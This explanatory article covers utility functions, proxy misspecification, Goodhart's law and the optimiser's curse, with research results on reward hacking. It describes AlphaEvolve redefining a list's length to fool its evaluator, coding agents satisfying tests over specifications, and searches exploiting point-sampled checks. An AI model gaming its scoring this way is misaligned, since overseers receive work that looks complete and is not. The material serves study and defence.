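# Controlling an automated optimiser through its utility function, and how wrong objectives cause harm

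## Utility functions, optimisers and the gap between score and goal

A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Engineers direct an automated system by writing this rule and having the system search for the outcome with the highest number. This works well when the rule matches what people want, but otherwise the system can follow the rule perfectly and still produce a bad result.

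A courier company might use a program that plans routes to minimise average delivery time. On a given day there are 100 parcels. Ninety-five go to addresses in town and take 30 minutes each, and five go to remote farms and take four hours each, so the average is 40.5 minutes. If the program may mark addresses as unreachable, and the average covers only parcels that arrive, it can drop the five farms without any malfunction. The reported average then falls by about a quarter, to 30 minutes, but five customers don't get their parcels.

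The route planner is an optimiser, a process that searches among options for a high score, whatever its method. A score is the number that the utility function assigns to one candidate, here one day's plan. Most optimisers run a search loop in which they propose candidates, score them, keep the best and build new candidates from those. Optimisation pressure is how hard the search pushes for a high score. A simple measure of it is the number of candidates tried, so a planner that compares a million routes applies more pressure than one that compares ten. In experiments on simulated traffic, epidemics, insulin dosing and a video game, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) uses a broader measure, the range of behaviours that a system can effectively search. That range depends on the model's size, how long it was trained, and what it can do and observe.

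The vocabulary varies between fields. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, note that "objective function", "cost function", "loss function" and "reward function" mean roughly the same thing. Systems usually maximise rewards and minimise the others, but minimising a cost is the same as maximising its negative.

True utility is how good an outcome is by the full standards of the people the system serves. The courier company wants parcels to reach everyone, soon and undamaged, at a reasonable price, with drivers who get home safely. Usually nobody has written all of this down, so the optimiser gets a proxy, a simpler function that someone can measure. U(x) is the proxy's score for plan x, and V(x) is the plan's true utility. The optimiser looks for the plan with the highest U. The loss from using the proxy is the difference in V between that plan and the one people want,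 which has the highest V.

The numerical difference between U and V matters much less. If the company doubles every score or adds ten to each, the same plan wins. What counts is the order in which the function puts the plans. (Where outcomes are uncertain and the optimiser maximises an average score, the spacing between scores matters too, though doubling and adding still change nothing.)

### Why people use proxies

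A search loop needs a score for every candidate, often before anyone has tried it. The courier company cannot run each of ten thousand plans for a month and then interview its customers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how AI models exploit the scores used to train them, describes true human preferences as expensive, noisy and hard to observe. In an example from Pan and colleagues, the designers of a video recommendation service may care about users' well-being, but clicks and watch time are far easier to count.

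Even someone with an unlimited budget for measurement would have to state what to measure. Rudner and Toner describe a robot that must move a mug from one place to another. The designer wants it to arrive within a certain time, with neither the mug nor anything else broken. The designer might give the robot a formula that rewards keeping a certain distance from other objects and subtracts points for slowness or for putting the mug in the wrong place. The designer would think of many requirements only after something had gone wrong. *Expectation Alignment* (2024), a paper on people who write objectives for an automated agent, names two sources of such errors: wrong beliefs about the agent, and a limited ability to work out what an objective implies. Both could explain the missing parcels. The manager may not have known that the program could mark addresses as unreachable, and so may have seen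 no reason to forbid it.

Stating the objective in plain language does not remove the difficulty. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) treats a user's prompt to an AI agent as a proxy for what the user intends. The prompt leaves out much of the user's understanding of the task, including which options they have already rejected and why. A capable language model can guess much of this from context that a formula cannot supply, but it has less to go on when only the user knows what is missing.

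People also disagree about what they want. Kerr (1975), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, a management paper on incentives, draws on a distinction between official and operative goals. Official goals, such as health care for all, are vague enough to offend almost nobody. Operative goals specify where the money will come from and which other goals will lose out, so they attract less support. A utility function is always operative, because its weights set the trade-offs between goals. Everyone at the courier company can agree on good service, but they may disagree when someone has to write down how many extra minutes in town a farm delivery is worth.

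Proxies can still be useful. Rudner and Toner point out that machine learning has advanced fastest on tasks with good-enough proxies. An image classifier learns to make as few errors as possible on a fixed set of labelled pictures, as a proxy for classifying any picture correctly. Predicting the next word of a text has turned out to be a powerful, if imperfect, proxy for giving sensible answers. Developers of language models now also train on human ratings, the judgments of other AI models and automatic checks such as unit tests, which run a piece of code and compare its output with the expected one. Wang and colleagues describe all of these as forms of compression, in which many different behaviours get the same score. For example, a checker that checks only the final answer gives the same score to a valid proof and a fabricated argument that reach the same answer.

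### Three kinds of misspecification

Misspecification is any difference between the proxy and true utility that changes which option the optimiser chooses. Wang and colleagues use a broader definition, under which a proxy is misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the order of true preferences. The narrower definition focuses on errors that have consequences. If a planner ranks two bad routes in the wrong order but never uses either, the error does no harm.

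One kind of error in a utility function is a wrong weight or sign. Suppose the courier company scores plans on the right factors, minutes and fuel, but gives fuel too little weight. The program will then send out half-empty vans to save a few seconds. A wrong sign is the extreme case. If a programmer adds points for lateness instead of subtracting them, the program will look for the latest possible deliveries, and a better search will make them later still.

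A proxy can also omit an attribute that matters to true utility. If the formula has no term for drivers' rest, the program will tend to cut breaks because they take time. A theorem on omitted attributes gives conditions under which continuing to optimise such a proxy eventually lowers true utility.

The proxy can also measure the right thing badly. Pan and colleagues give the example of a city that wants to reduce congestion but monitors traffic speed only on its highways, because monitoring every road costs too much. Optimising highway speed pushes the congestion onto local streets.

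Whether a gap is a measurement fault or an omission depends partly on how one describes the goal. If the company cares about how long customers wait, leaving the five undelivered parcels out of the average is a measurement fault, and the repair is a better way to compute the average. If the company treats speed and coverage as separate aims, the formula omits coverage and needs a new term for it.

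An error in a utility function does not always do harm. Pan and colleagues built nine faulty proxies across four simulated environments, trained systems on each, and graded the results by the intended objective. The proxies gave wrong weights to parts of the objective, substituted a different quantity for the same concept, or measured over too narrow an area or period. True performance dropped in five of the nine cases. In the traffic simulation, giving too little weight to lane changes did harm, but giving too little weight to acceleration did not. In the video game Riverraid, the researchers rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and took the ordinary game score as the true objective. The more capable systems generally still scored well, because a plane that survives passes more checkpoints. An error therefore does harm when it favours a bad option that the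 system is able to take. The researchers could check this because they had written down the true objective, which people who deploy real systems can seldom do.

### Failures that look similar

A bad result can also come from an optimiser too weak to find good options. If the courier program tries ten routes and returns the least bad, the remedy is more search. The score helps to distinguish this problem from a misspecified objective, under which a plan can have an excellent score and still lead to a poor outcome. A weak optimiser fails to find plans that would score higher.

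A faulty objective can also go unnoticed until a model is good enough at optimising it. In one of the traffic simulations by Pan and colleagues, cars had to merge from a ramp onto a highway, and a model controlled a few of them. The intended goal was a short average commute, but the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller models let their cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger models, given the same proxy, stopped their cars on the ramp. The far more numerous cars on the highway then kept their speed, which raised the average speed, but the average commute grew longer because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

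A trained system can also pursue something other than its stated objective, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. A route planner trained in a city where the fastest routes always use the ring road might learn to favour ring roads, and keep favouring them in a city where they are slow, even though the company's formula rewards speed. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) credits Di Langosco and colleagues with a partly formal definition from 2022, under which the system's behaviour looks more like the pursuit of a goal than like aimless action, yet earns a low true reward. They left open how low the reward must be. Usage is loose, and Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation among the terms closely related to reward hacking, which means raising the score by exploiting how it is measured instead of doing the intended task. The distinction still matters because changing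 the formula will not fix goal misgeneralisation if the formula was already right.

Rudner and Toner locate faults by comparing three descriptions of a system. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, the design specification is the objective the designer builds in, and the revealed specification is what the system does in use. Misspecification is a mismatch between the ideal and design specifications. A weak search or a misgeneralised goal causes a mismatch between the design and revealed specifications. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* divides research along similar lines, with separate headings for defining a system's purpose, building the system, and checking that it works as specified. A system that works as specified can still have a bad specification. Harm can also occur for unrelated reasons when the specification is good, and Rudner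 and Toner mention designers who are malicious or indifferent.

### Midas, Goodhart and Kerr

The idea is much older than computers. In the story of King Midas, the god Bacchus offers the king whatever reward he chooses for returning the god's foster-father. Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold. Bacchus grants the wish as worded, and the king's bread hardens and his wine turns to liquid gold. The fault lies in the request, which makes no exception for food and drink. Midas is lucky that Bacchus agrees to cancel the gift when he begs for release. The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a similar warning about machines in 1960, and Walsh (2026), in *AI's 'King Midas' problem*, still uses the king's name for badly thought-out instructions to AI.

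Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, arrived at his version through a failure of British monetary policy. In 1970 the Bank published his work on how much money people and firms hold at different incomes and interest rates, a relationship that looked stable. The Bank used this as one argument for ending direct limits on bank lending and relying on interest rates instead, and the policy changed in 1971. In *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), a reprint of his 1975 paper, Goodhart calls what followed troublesome.

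In his memoir *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that the relationship broke down within a couple of years. Banks began to compete for deposits with better interest rates, and the broad measure of money that officials relied on grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain. A narrower measure remained stable. Similar relationships were failing in most developed countries, and the worst failure was almost always in the measure that the central bank had chosen as its main indicator. In what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference in Australia, Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. Critics blamed the British episode on monetary policy that had been too lax. Goodhart attributed a large part of the effect, but not all of it, to the banks' response.

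The popular version of Goodhart's law, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern put into words in 1997, is that any measure stops being reliable once people turn it into a target. This is much broader than Goodhart's own claim, which was about a relationship that failed because banks changed their behaviour under a new policy. An automated search can break the link between measure and goal even when nobody changes their behaviour, because it can reach options unlike those in which people had observed the link.

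In a 1975 paper, Kerr argued that many organisations reward behaviour they are trying to discourage and fail to reward the behaviour they want. Society hopes that professors will teach well, for example, but rewards them almost entirely for research. Kerr's 1995 update of the paper retains the case of an insurance company that measured the accuracy of its claims payments by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained when they were underpaid but mostly kept quiet when they were overpaid, so new staff soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" The same company gave a 5 per cent rise for outstanding work and 4 per cent for nearly everyone else, but cancelled the whole rise after three absences or late arrivals in six months. Because outstanding work was worth one percentage point and attendance four or five, the company got attendance. The complaint count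 was a faulty measure of accuracy, and the pay rule gave too much weight to attendance.

Kerr blames such systems partly on managers' fascination with simple, quantifiable standards and on too much attention to the parts of a job that are easy to see. He also lists hypocrisy, where the people in charge quietly want what they are getting, and a concern for fairness over efficiency, neither of which is an error in specification. Boettger and Greer (1994) defend the practice in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*. They argue that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that rewarding one while hoping for the other can be a sensible way to do it.

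That defence relies on people who respond to more than the formal reward. Kerr accepts that some employees care about doing a job well whatever the pay scheme encourages. But if an optimiser works only from its score, anything people hope for but leave out of the function has no effect on the search.

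## How a utility function steers an automated search

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, searches for better computer programs. The user provides a program that does some job, perhaps badly, and a function that scores it. Large language models then repeatedly rewrite the program to raise its score. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a division of work in which a human defines "What?" and the system figures out "How?". The scoring function is the utility function, and because it is explicit code, its influence on the search is easier to follow than in most systems.

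### One search loop, step by step

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) lists three things that a user supplies to AlphaEvolve. The problem statement describes the goal in ordinary language. The initial program is a simple first attempt. The evaluation function, which AlphaEvolve cannot modify, runs on every candidate program and returns one or more scores.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of joining 50 points with as many lines as possible without forming a triangle or a closed loop of four lines. The initial program could draw a few lines at random. The evaluation function could run the program and score it by the number of lines it draws, minus a penalty for every triangle or four-line loop.

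AlphaEvolve begins each round by drawing one parent program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration. It then writes a prompt containing these programs, their scores and the problem statement. A language model proposes an edit that gives the lines to replace and the new ones. The 2025 version used a fast model to produce many ideas and a slower, more capable one for occasional better ideas.

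The system then applies the edit and scores the new program. Scoring can take seconds or around 100 hours of computing time. To save computation, users can order the tests from easiest to hardest, so that the system skips the harder tests if a program does badly on the easy ones.

Next, the system selects which programs to keep. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), it returns only correct, high-ranking programs to the database. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) adds that the ranking can depend on variety as well as score, and that the database deletes some programs when it is full. Variety helps because a search that builds only on its best program can get stuck where every small change worsens the score, even though a very different program would do better.

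The loop then starts again from the updated database and runs for thousands of rounds. In each round, the evaluation function determines which programs survive, and the language model uses the survivors and their scores as examples for the next.

In most of their experiments, Georgiev and colleagues added a second search inside the first. The evolving programs searched for a figure instead of drawing one directly. Each program had a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to find the best figure it could, and it received that figure's score. A single call to a language model could therefore lead to a search through millions of figures. This saves money, but it also puts far more optimisation pressure on the evaluation function than one would expect from the number of language model calls.

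The method often works. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of the 67 mathematical problems that Georgiev and colleagues tried, and matched it for another 36. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), which announced the system, reports that Google schedules work in its data centres with a rule AlphaEvolve found, and that the rule recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources worldwide.

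Other systems go through the same steps but choose differently which candidate to build on. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested three search rules on coding agents. AIDE explores a branching tree of versions and expands the most promising one so far. Linear revises a single version repeatedly and returns the last one. Autoresearch, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, also follows a single chain but keeps the version with the best score. None of the three rules prevented reward hacking. Fortune (2026) describes a test in which autoresearch ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 ways to speed up the training of a small language model. Together, these changes sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11 per cent.

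### What the weights decide

Many utility functions combine several aims by giving each a weight. Suppose the courier company grades three plans from 0 to 1 on speed and safety. Plan A gets 0.9 for speed and 0.4 for safety, plan B gets 0.7 for both, and plan C gets 0.3 for speed and 0.95 for safety. If w is the weight on speed, the total score is

U = w × speed + (1 − w) × safety.

| Weights (speed / safety) | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Plan chosen |
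|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.625 | B |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.495 | A |
| 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.82 | C |

The planner chooses plan A when w is above 0.6, plan C when w is below about 0.385, and plan B in between. A company that means to set w to 0.5 but types 0.58 still gets plan B, while one that means 0.59 but types 0.61 gets plan A, which has a safety grade of 0.4 instead of 0.7. The size of an error in the weights is therefore a poor guide to the harm it does.

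Some compromises never win, whatever the weights. Suppose there is also a plan D, with 0.5 for speed and 0.8 for safety. It is safer than B and faster than C, so a sensible manager might well prefer it. But C has a higher total than D whenever w is below about 0.43, and B has a higher total than D whenever w is above about 0.33, so D never has the highest total. A manager who wants D needs another kind of rule, such as "the fastest plan with a safety grade of at least 0.8".

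Multiplying every total by a positive constant doesn't change the planner's choice, but multiplying by a negative constant reverses the order. With equal weights, multiplying by −1 turns the totals for A, B and C into −0.65, −0.70 and −0.625. The highest is now −0.625, so the planner picks C, which originally had the lowest total.

A curved rescaling, such as squaring every total, stretches some gaps between scores more than others. If the totals are positive, squaring keeps them in the same order, so it doesn't change the planner's choice when the company knows how each plan will turn out. It can change the choice when outcomes are uncertain, because the planner then compares averages. Suppose a fifth plan depends on the weather and is equally likely to total 0.9 or 0.45. Its average is 0.675, so the planner prefers B, which is certain to total 0.70. After squaring, the fifth plan's outcomes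 are worth 0.81 and about 0.20. Their average is about 0.51, which beats B's 0.49, so the planner chooses the fifth plan. Squaring widens the gaps at the top of the scale, so very good outcomes count for more. A square root narrows those gaps and makes the planner more cautious.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) describe a training run ruined by a reversed sign. They were training a language model to continue texts in ways that people rated highly, with a penalty that kept its writing close to natural language. A code change introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually produce gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so training produced a model that was optimised for low ratings but still wrote fluently.

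The human raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. They did so correctly, but the reversed sign turned those low ratings into rewards, so the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, whatever the opening. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that something like the cord that stops a Toyota assembly line would have allowed any rater to halt the run.

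### Filter, training signal and instruction

An objective can be a filter outside a system, a training signal that shapes a model, or an instruction that a model interprets. The same words or formula can control behaviour much more tightly in one role than in another.

AlphaEvolve uses an evaluation function to filter the programs its language model proposes. The model can propose anything, including nonsense, but AlphaEvolve eventually discards programs that score badly. This gives tight control over whatever the function measures, because no program can become the reported best without the best score, but no control over anything else. The filtering also requires an automatic test, so Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need experiments by hand.

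A training signal adjusts the model's parameters so that outputs like those that scored well become more likely. The scoring function is usually no longer used once the model is in use, so the developer relies on the tendencies that training produced. Control is looser because nothing checks a new output against the objective unless someone adds a filter.

The model also learns from the scores people actually give, which may not follow the standard the developer had in mind. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, using human comparisons of summaries. They told the raters to penalise inaccuracy and repetition but did not mention copying. The trained model copied whole sentences 71 per cent of the time for the Reddit posts and 98 per cent for the news, and raters preferred its summaries to ones written by people in 96 and 84 per cent of cases respectively.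 The ratings rewarded copying even though the objective did not explicitly call for it. Copying kept the summaries accurate, but the researchers suspected that some raters had mainly checked for copied sentences because that was quick.

An instruction gives the loosest control, because its effect depends on how the model interprets it, but it can convey things that nobody knows how to put into a formula. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for small Nikodym sets, which are sets of points in a finite grid that satisfy a condition on lines. In a grid of q × q points, the first sets it found left out only on the order of q log q points. The researchers then reran the experiment and told the system that it was possible to leave out about q^(3/2) points, which is far more when q is large. It immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and later reached the full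 amount. The hint changed where the language model searched, while the measure of success stayed the same.

Instructions and filters can conflict. If the problem statement asks for fast, simple code but the evaluation function measures only speed, complicated fast programs will survive. Zhao and colleagues gave coding agents a written specification and visible tests, and the agents satisfied the tests more fully than the specification. AlphaEvolve partly addresses this problem by having a separate language model grade each program for a quality such as simplicity, then adding that grade to the other scores. The instruction to write simple code then affects which programs survive, although the grade still depends on how the model interprets "simple".

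### Correct weights can make training worse

Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found in *Misaligned by Design*, a US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, that the user's own utility function can be the wrong training signal even when the user has stated their priorities correctly. Their main example is a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. A false alarm is an inconvenience, but a missed case can be fatal, so they suppose that a miss is 99 times as bad.

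The model gives a probability to each possible diagnosis. During training it receives a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct diagnosis. The penalty is close to zero when the model is confident and right, and very large when it is confident and wrong. A common way to build in the user's priorities is to give the penalty 99 times as much weight in cases of pneumonia as in other cases. Autor and colleagues compared this with training on the unweighted penalty and then using the 99-to-1 weights to adjust the model's probabilities. They judged both methods by the weighted penalty, which the first method trains the model to minimise.

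The second method worked better. Over five runs, the models adjusted afterwards had an average weighted penalty of 0.749, about 7 per cent lower than the 0.805 for those trained with the weights. The adjusted models were ahead at every stage of training, and their final diagnoses were worth more to the user, with an average utility of 0.309 against 0.292.

Autor and colleagues explain this by separating two tasks. A classifier has to learn how likely pneumonia is in each X-ray, and it has to choose what to report given that likelihood. The weights give the right incentive for choosing but can weaken the incentive to learn. With only two possible diagnoses, if the probability of pneumonia is q, the best report under 99-to-1 weights is

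99q / (99q + 1 − q).

The formula gives 0.99 for an X-ray with a 0.5 probability of pneumonia and 0.999 for one with a 0.9 probability. The second patient is much more likely to have pneumonia, but the reports are almost the same. Learning to tell the two X-rays apart therefore reduces the model's penalty very little, and because training works by reducing the penalty, it does little to improve the distinction. Increasing all the weights by the same factor does not help, because engineers would normally compensate with smaller training steps.

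Models trained on the unweighted penalty, with no adjustment, did worse on the weighted penalty than models trained with the weights.

Adjusting afterwards gave a lower average weighted penalty in all seven of the paper's comparisons, which covered chest X-rays and images of everyday objects. The benefit was sometimes small. For infiltration, a hazy area in the lung, the penalty fell by only 1.4 per cent, and the final diagnoses were no more useful. The paper covers only classification, and it notes that weighted training could do better where the early stages of learning are very easy. Earlier work on two-class problems had suggested that engineers should account for penalties at some stage, but that the choice of stage mattered less. Still, the pneumonia result shows that a function suited to judging a model's decisions can be the wrong one for training it.

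### Finding the objective by running the search

Mathematicians working with AlphaEvolve often learned what they wanted only after seeing what the search produced, whereas the hospital in the pneumonia example can say in advance which mistakes are worse. Bäuerle and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave 11 mathematicians from universities in the United States and Europe, some of whom rarely wrote code, access to the system for three months. The mathematicians created more than 2,300 experiments on problems they chose themselves, and the work led to several published papers. The researchers interviewed the participants and studied their messages and experiment records.

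An AI assistant turned each participant's description into a problem statement, an initial program and an evaluation function. Most participants started with a rough description and expected to revise it. One deliberately planned little, preferring to correct the assistant's first guess. Another participant's records show a series of short experiments on one problem, each followed by changes, before any run lasting several days. Bäuerle and colleagues use the term "intentmaking" for this process of discovering and refining goals by using the system.

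Participants also had to work out how to score failures. One wanted to slice all the edges of a shape with as few flat cuts as possible. The search was making no progress because the score did not show how close a failed attempt was to success. The participant asked for partial scores. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested giving credit for slicing almost all the edges, but the participant pointed out that slicing 99 per cent of them is a very different problem from slicing them all. The team member then proposed a high penalty for missed edges, so that the search could pass through incomplete solutions but would still favour complete ones.

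Georgiev and colleagues found something similar when they searched for arrangements of cylinders that all touch one another. Scoring arrangements by the distances between cylinders made the search faster and more successful than counting the touching cylinders. Both scores can recognise a perfect arrangement, but they rank imperfect ones differently, and the search builds its next candidates from those. A mistake in ranking two bad options can therefore send the search in the wrong direction, even if nobody would ever use either of them.

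Reward hacking was frequent. One participant reported that AlphaEvolve "created a new class type list in which it updated the meaning of length". Python, the language of these experiments, lets a program define its own kind of list and set the number returned as its length, so an evaluation function that reads the length gets whatever number the program set. AlphaEvolve could control the objects that the evaluation function measured, even though it could not edit the function itself.

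Other loopholes came from the mathematics. Some conditions must hold everywhere, such as a curve staying above zero, but the evaluation function may check them only at selected points. A candidate can then pass while breaking the condition between those points. Georgiev and colleagues describe the search exploiting such approximations.

Bäuerle and colleagues built two safeguards into the set-up. In the test stage, users ran their code and evaluation function in an isolated environment and checked the scores and pictures before starting a long search. This exposed common errors in the specification while they were still easy to fix. A critique agent, a language model with a list of known reward hacks, also examined the set-up and caught many familiar loopholes.

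Neither safeguard caught every hack. Hacks were still common during the search, and one participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". This is to be expected, because a short test examines the starting program, while a long search may produce tens of thousands of programs that nobody has seen. A list of known hacks is also of limited use against new ones. Bäuerle and colleagues do not report how many hacks each safeguard caught or missed, and they acknowledge that they have limited evidence that their tools are effective.

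Participants looked for the remaining problems by inspecting the pictures and mathematical objects that a program produced, since a program of more than 1,000 lines was too long to read efficiently. Some added a second score as a check, such as the best result that broke no rules. When they found a loophole, they changed the evaluation function and ran another experiment. They could do this freely because they faced no strict limits on computing costs, whereas most academic and industrial users would have fewer chances to correct the objective.

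## Why picking the highest score magnifies errors in the score

Every score contains some error, and a search that keeps the highest-scoring candidate tends to keep one with a large error in its favour. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses this effect for people who estimate the value of several options and pick the one with the highest estimate. Even if the estimates are unbiased (neither too high nor too low on average), the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate.

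In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero. The error in each estimate follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, even though each estimate on its own averages zero. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate therefore overestimates its value by 0.85 on average.

The disappointment shrinks when the options differ in true value, because the option with the highest score is then more often the best one. If the true values are 1 apart, the decision-maker picks the best option 73 per cent of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54. If they are 3 apart, the figures are 98 per cent and 0.07. The disappointment figures come from a correction that Smith and Winkler (2007) issued to fix an error in their simulation. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54, so the disappointment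 shrinks more slowly than the paper first reported.

A similar effect in auctions is called the winner's curse. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of an item worth $10 to every bidder, where each bids $10 plus or minus a random error. No bidder is biased, but the winner is probably someone who bid too much. The US university RIT summarises a study that found such a pattern in two decades of American home sales. Buyers who paid more than the asking price, a sign of a bidding war, later earned annual returns about 1.3 percentage points lower than other buyers. An optimiser differs from an auction in that it selects among its own estimates of many options, rather than many people's estimates of one item.

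The optimiser's curse also makes options that are hard to judge more likely to be chosen. Arbital describes five actions worth $10 each, whose estimates have a standard deviation of $2, and five that lose $20 each, whose estimates have a standard deviation of $100. If the errors are normally distributed, one of the five bad actions has the highest estimate about 90 per cent of the time.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "Goodhart's Curse" for the combination of the optimiser's curse and Goodhart's law. An optimiser that maximises a proxy U in place of true utility V tends to find options for which U overestimates V. A stronger search covers more options, so it can find larger errors. Arbital notes that the problem also affects methods that never list their options, such as training that repeatedly adjusts a model in whichever direction raises its score.

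### How much of a high score is real

The size of the overestimate is easy to work out in a simple model. Let score = V + E, where V is a candidate's true value and E is an independent error. Both follow normal distributions with mean 0. Let

k = var(V) / (var(V) + var(E)),

where var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. A candidate with score s then has an expected true value of k × s.

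This holds because the remainder, V − k × score, is independent of the score. Their covariance is var(V) − k × (var(V) + var(E)), which is zero by the definition of k, and in this model zero covariance implies independence. The remainder therefore averages 0 at every score, so the expected value of V at a score of s is k × s. If the two variances are equal, k is one half, so on average V makes up half of any score and error makes up the other half.

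The table gives average results when both variances are 1.

| Candidates tried | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Overestimate | Highest true value among all candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

More search helps here, as the best-scoring of a million candidates is about three times as good as the best-scoring of ten. But the overestimate grows just as fast, and the loss from using the proxy rises from 0.45 to 1.42. Search is less useful when scores are noisier. If the error variance is 3 instead of 1, only a quarter of each score reflects true value on average, and the winner among a million candidates has a true value of 2.4 instead of 3.4. Picking the highest score is still the best available strategy in this model. Arbital credits this observation to the researcher Scott Garrabrant.

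Smith and Winkler propose discounting high estimates in this way before acting on them. If all the scores are equally noisy, the discount multiplies every score by the same k, so it corrects the forecast but does not change the choice. It can change the choice when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose var(V) is 1. A score of 3 with an error variance of 9 implies an expected true value of 0.3, while a score of 2 with an error variance of 1 implies 1.0, so the lower-scoring candidate is the better choice. However, someone has to estimate these variances, and Arbital warns that a wide search will tend to find options for which those estimates are badly wrong.

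### Heavy-tailed errors

More search helps in the normal model because very large errors are extremely rare. An error is heavy-tailed if, as x grows, the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the probability of an error above x is 1/x² for every x above 1, while true values still follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Among ten candidates, the largest error is typically about 4, so true values still have some influence on which candidate wins. Among a million, the largest error is typically about 1,200 and the next largest about 770. The true values lie roughly between −5 and 5, so the winner is almost always the candidate with the largest error, and on average it is hardly better than one picked at random.

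Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this result. They model optimisation as accepting only candidates whose score exceeds a threshold, and then raise the threshold without limit. The expected true value of the accepted candidates falls back to the average of all candidates if:

- the error is independent of the true value;
- the true value has a finite average;
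- the error is heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense, so that when two independent errors have a very large sum, one of them almost certainly accounts for most of it;
- extreme true values are sufficiently rarer than extreme errors.

They also proved that raising the threshold makes the expected true value grow without limit if true value has no upper limit, the error is independent of true value, and the error's tail falls faster than any exponential.

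Developers often try to limit the effect of errors in a reward by penalising a language model for moving away from its original behaviour. They usually measure this change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model gives every output the same probability as before. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty may not help when errors are heavy-tailed. A model can give its usual answers almost all the time and, very rarely, an answer with an enormous score. Its average score can then be arbitrarily high while the KL divergence stays close to zero and true utility hardly improves. This can happen even if the errors are not independent of true utility. Kwa and colleagues prove that such models exist, but training might not find them. They think training would more likely move the model far from its starting point.

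To investigate whether errors are heavy-tailed in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores from two reward models, which are trained to predict human ratings. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. This suggests the errors were light-tailed too, but the researchers acknowledge that errors are probably not independent of true value.

Errors that depend on the true value can do harm even when they follow a bell curve. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and a reward model picks one. If the errors vary most for the worst answers, the highest scores go more often to bad answers as N grows, and a large enough N gives worse results than a random choice. In one simulation, with true values between about −1.7 and 1.7, the average true value of the chosen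 answer fell by 1.9 from its peak.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) constructs an example of the strong form, in which the error is heavy-tailed and the largest errors mostly occur in candidates with low true value. Raising the score then pushes true value towards its minimum instead of its average.

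Gui and colleagues also tested 13 reward models on five tasks, using 32 answers to each prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, all of which involved writing code, the top-scoring eighth of the answers was worse than average. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, correctness was highest at N = 2 and about 6 percentage points lower at N = 32. With Starling-7B, any selection reduced correctness, and at N = 32 it was 16.5 points lower than with a single random answer. Kwa and colleagues had found that the scores of a Starling model of the same size were probably light-tailed. Gui and colleagues found that the spread of the top scores poorly predicted where limiting N would help, so light-tailed scores offer little reassurance unless someone also checks the top-scoring answers.

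A curve that is still rising is also only weak evidence that true value will keep rising. In simulations with slightly heavy tails, true value was still increasing at N = 512, although the theory implies that it must eventually fall.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which selecting on a proxy can fail:

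- **Regressional:** selecting for a high score also selects for error, as in the normal model.
- **Extremal:** the highest scores lie outside the range in which people saw the score and the goal go together.
- **Causal:** the score and the goal go together without the score causing the goal, so raising the score does not advance the goal.
- **Adversarial:** an agent with a different goal manipulates the proxy.

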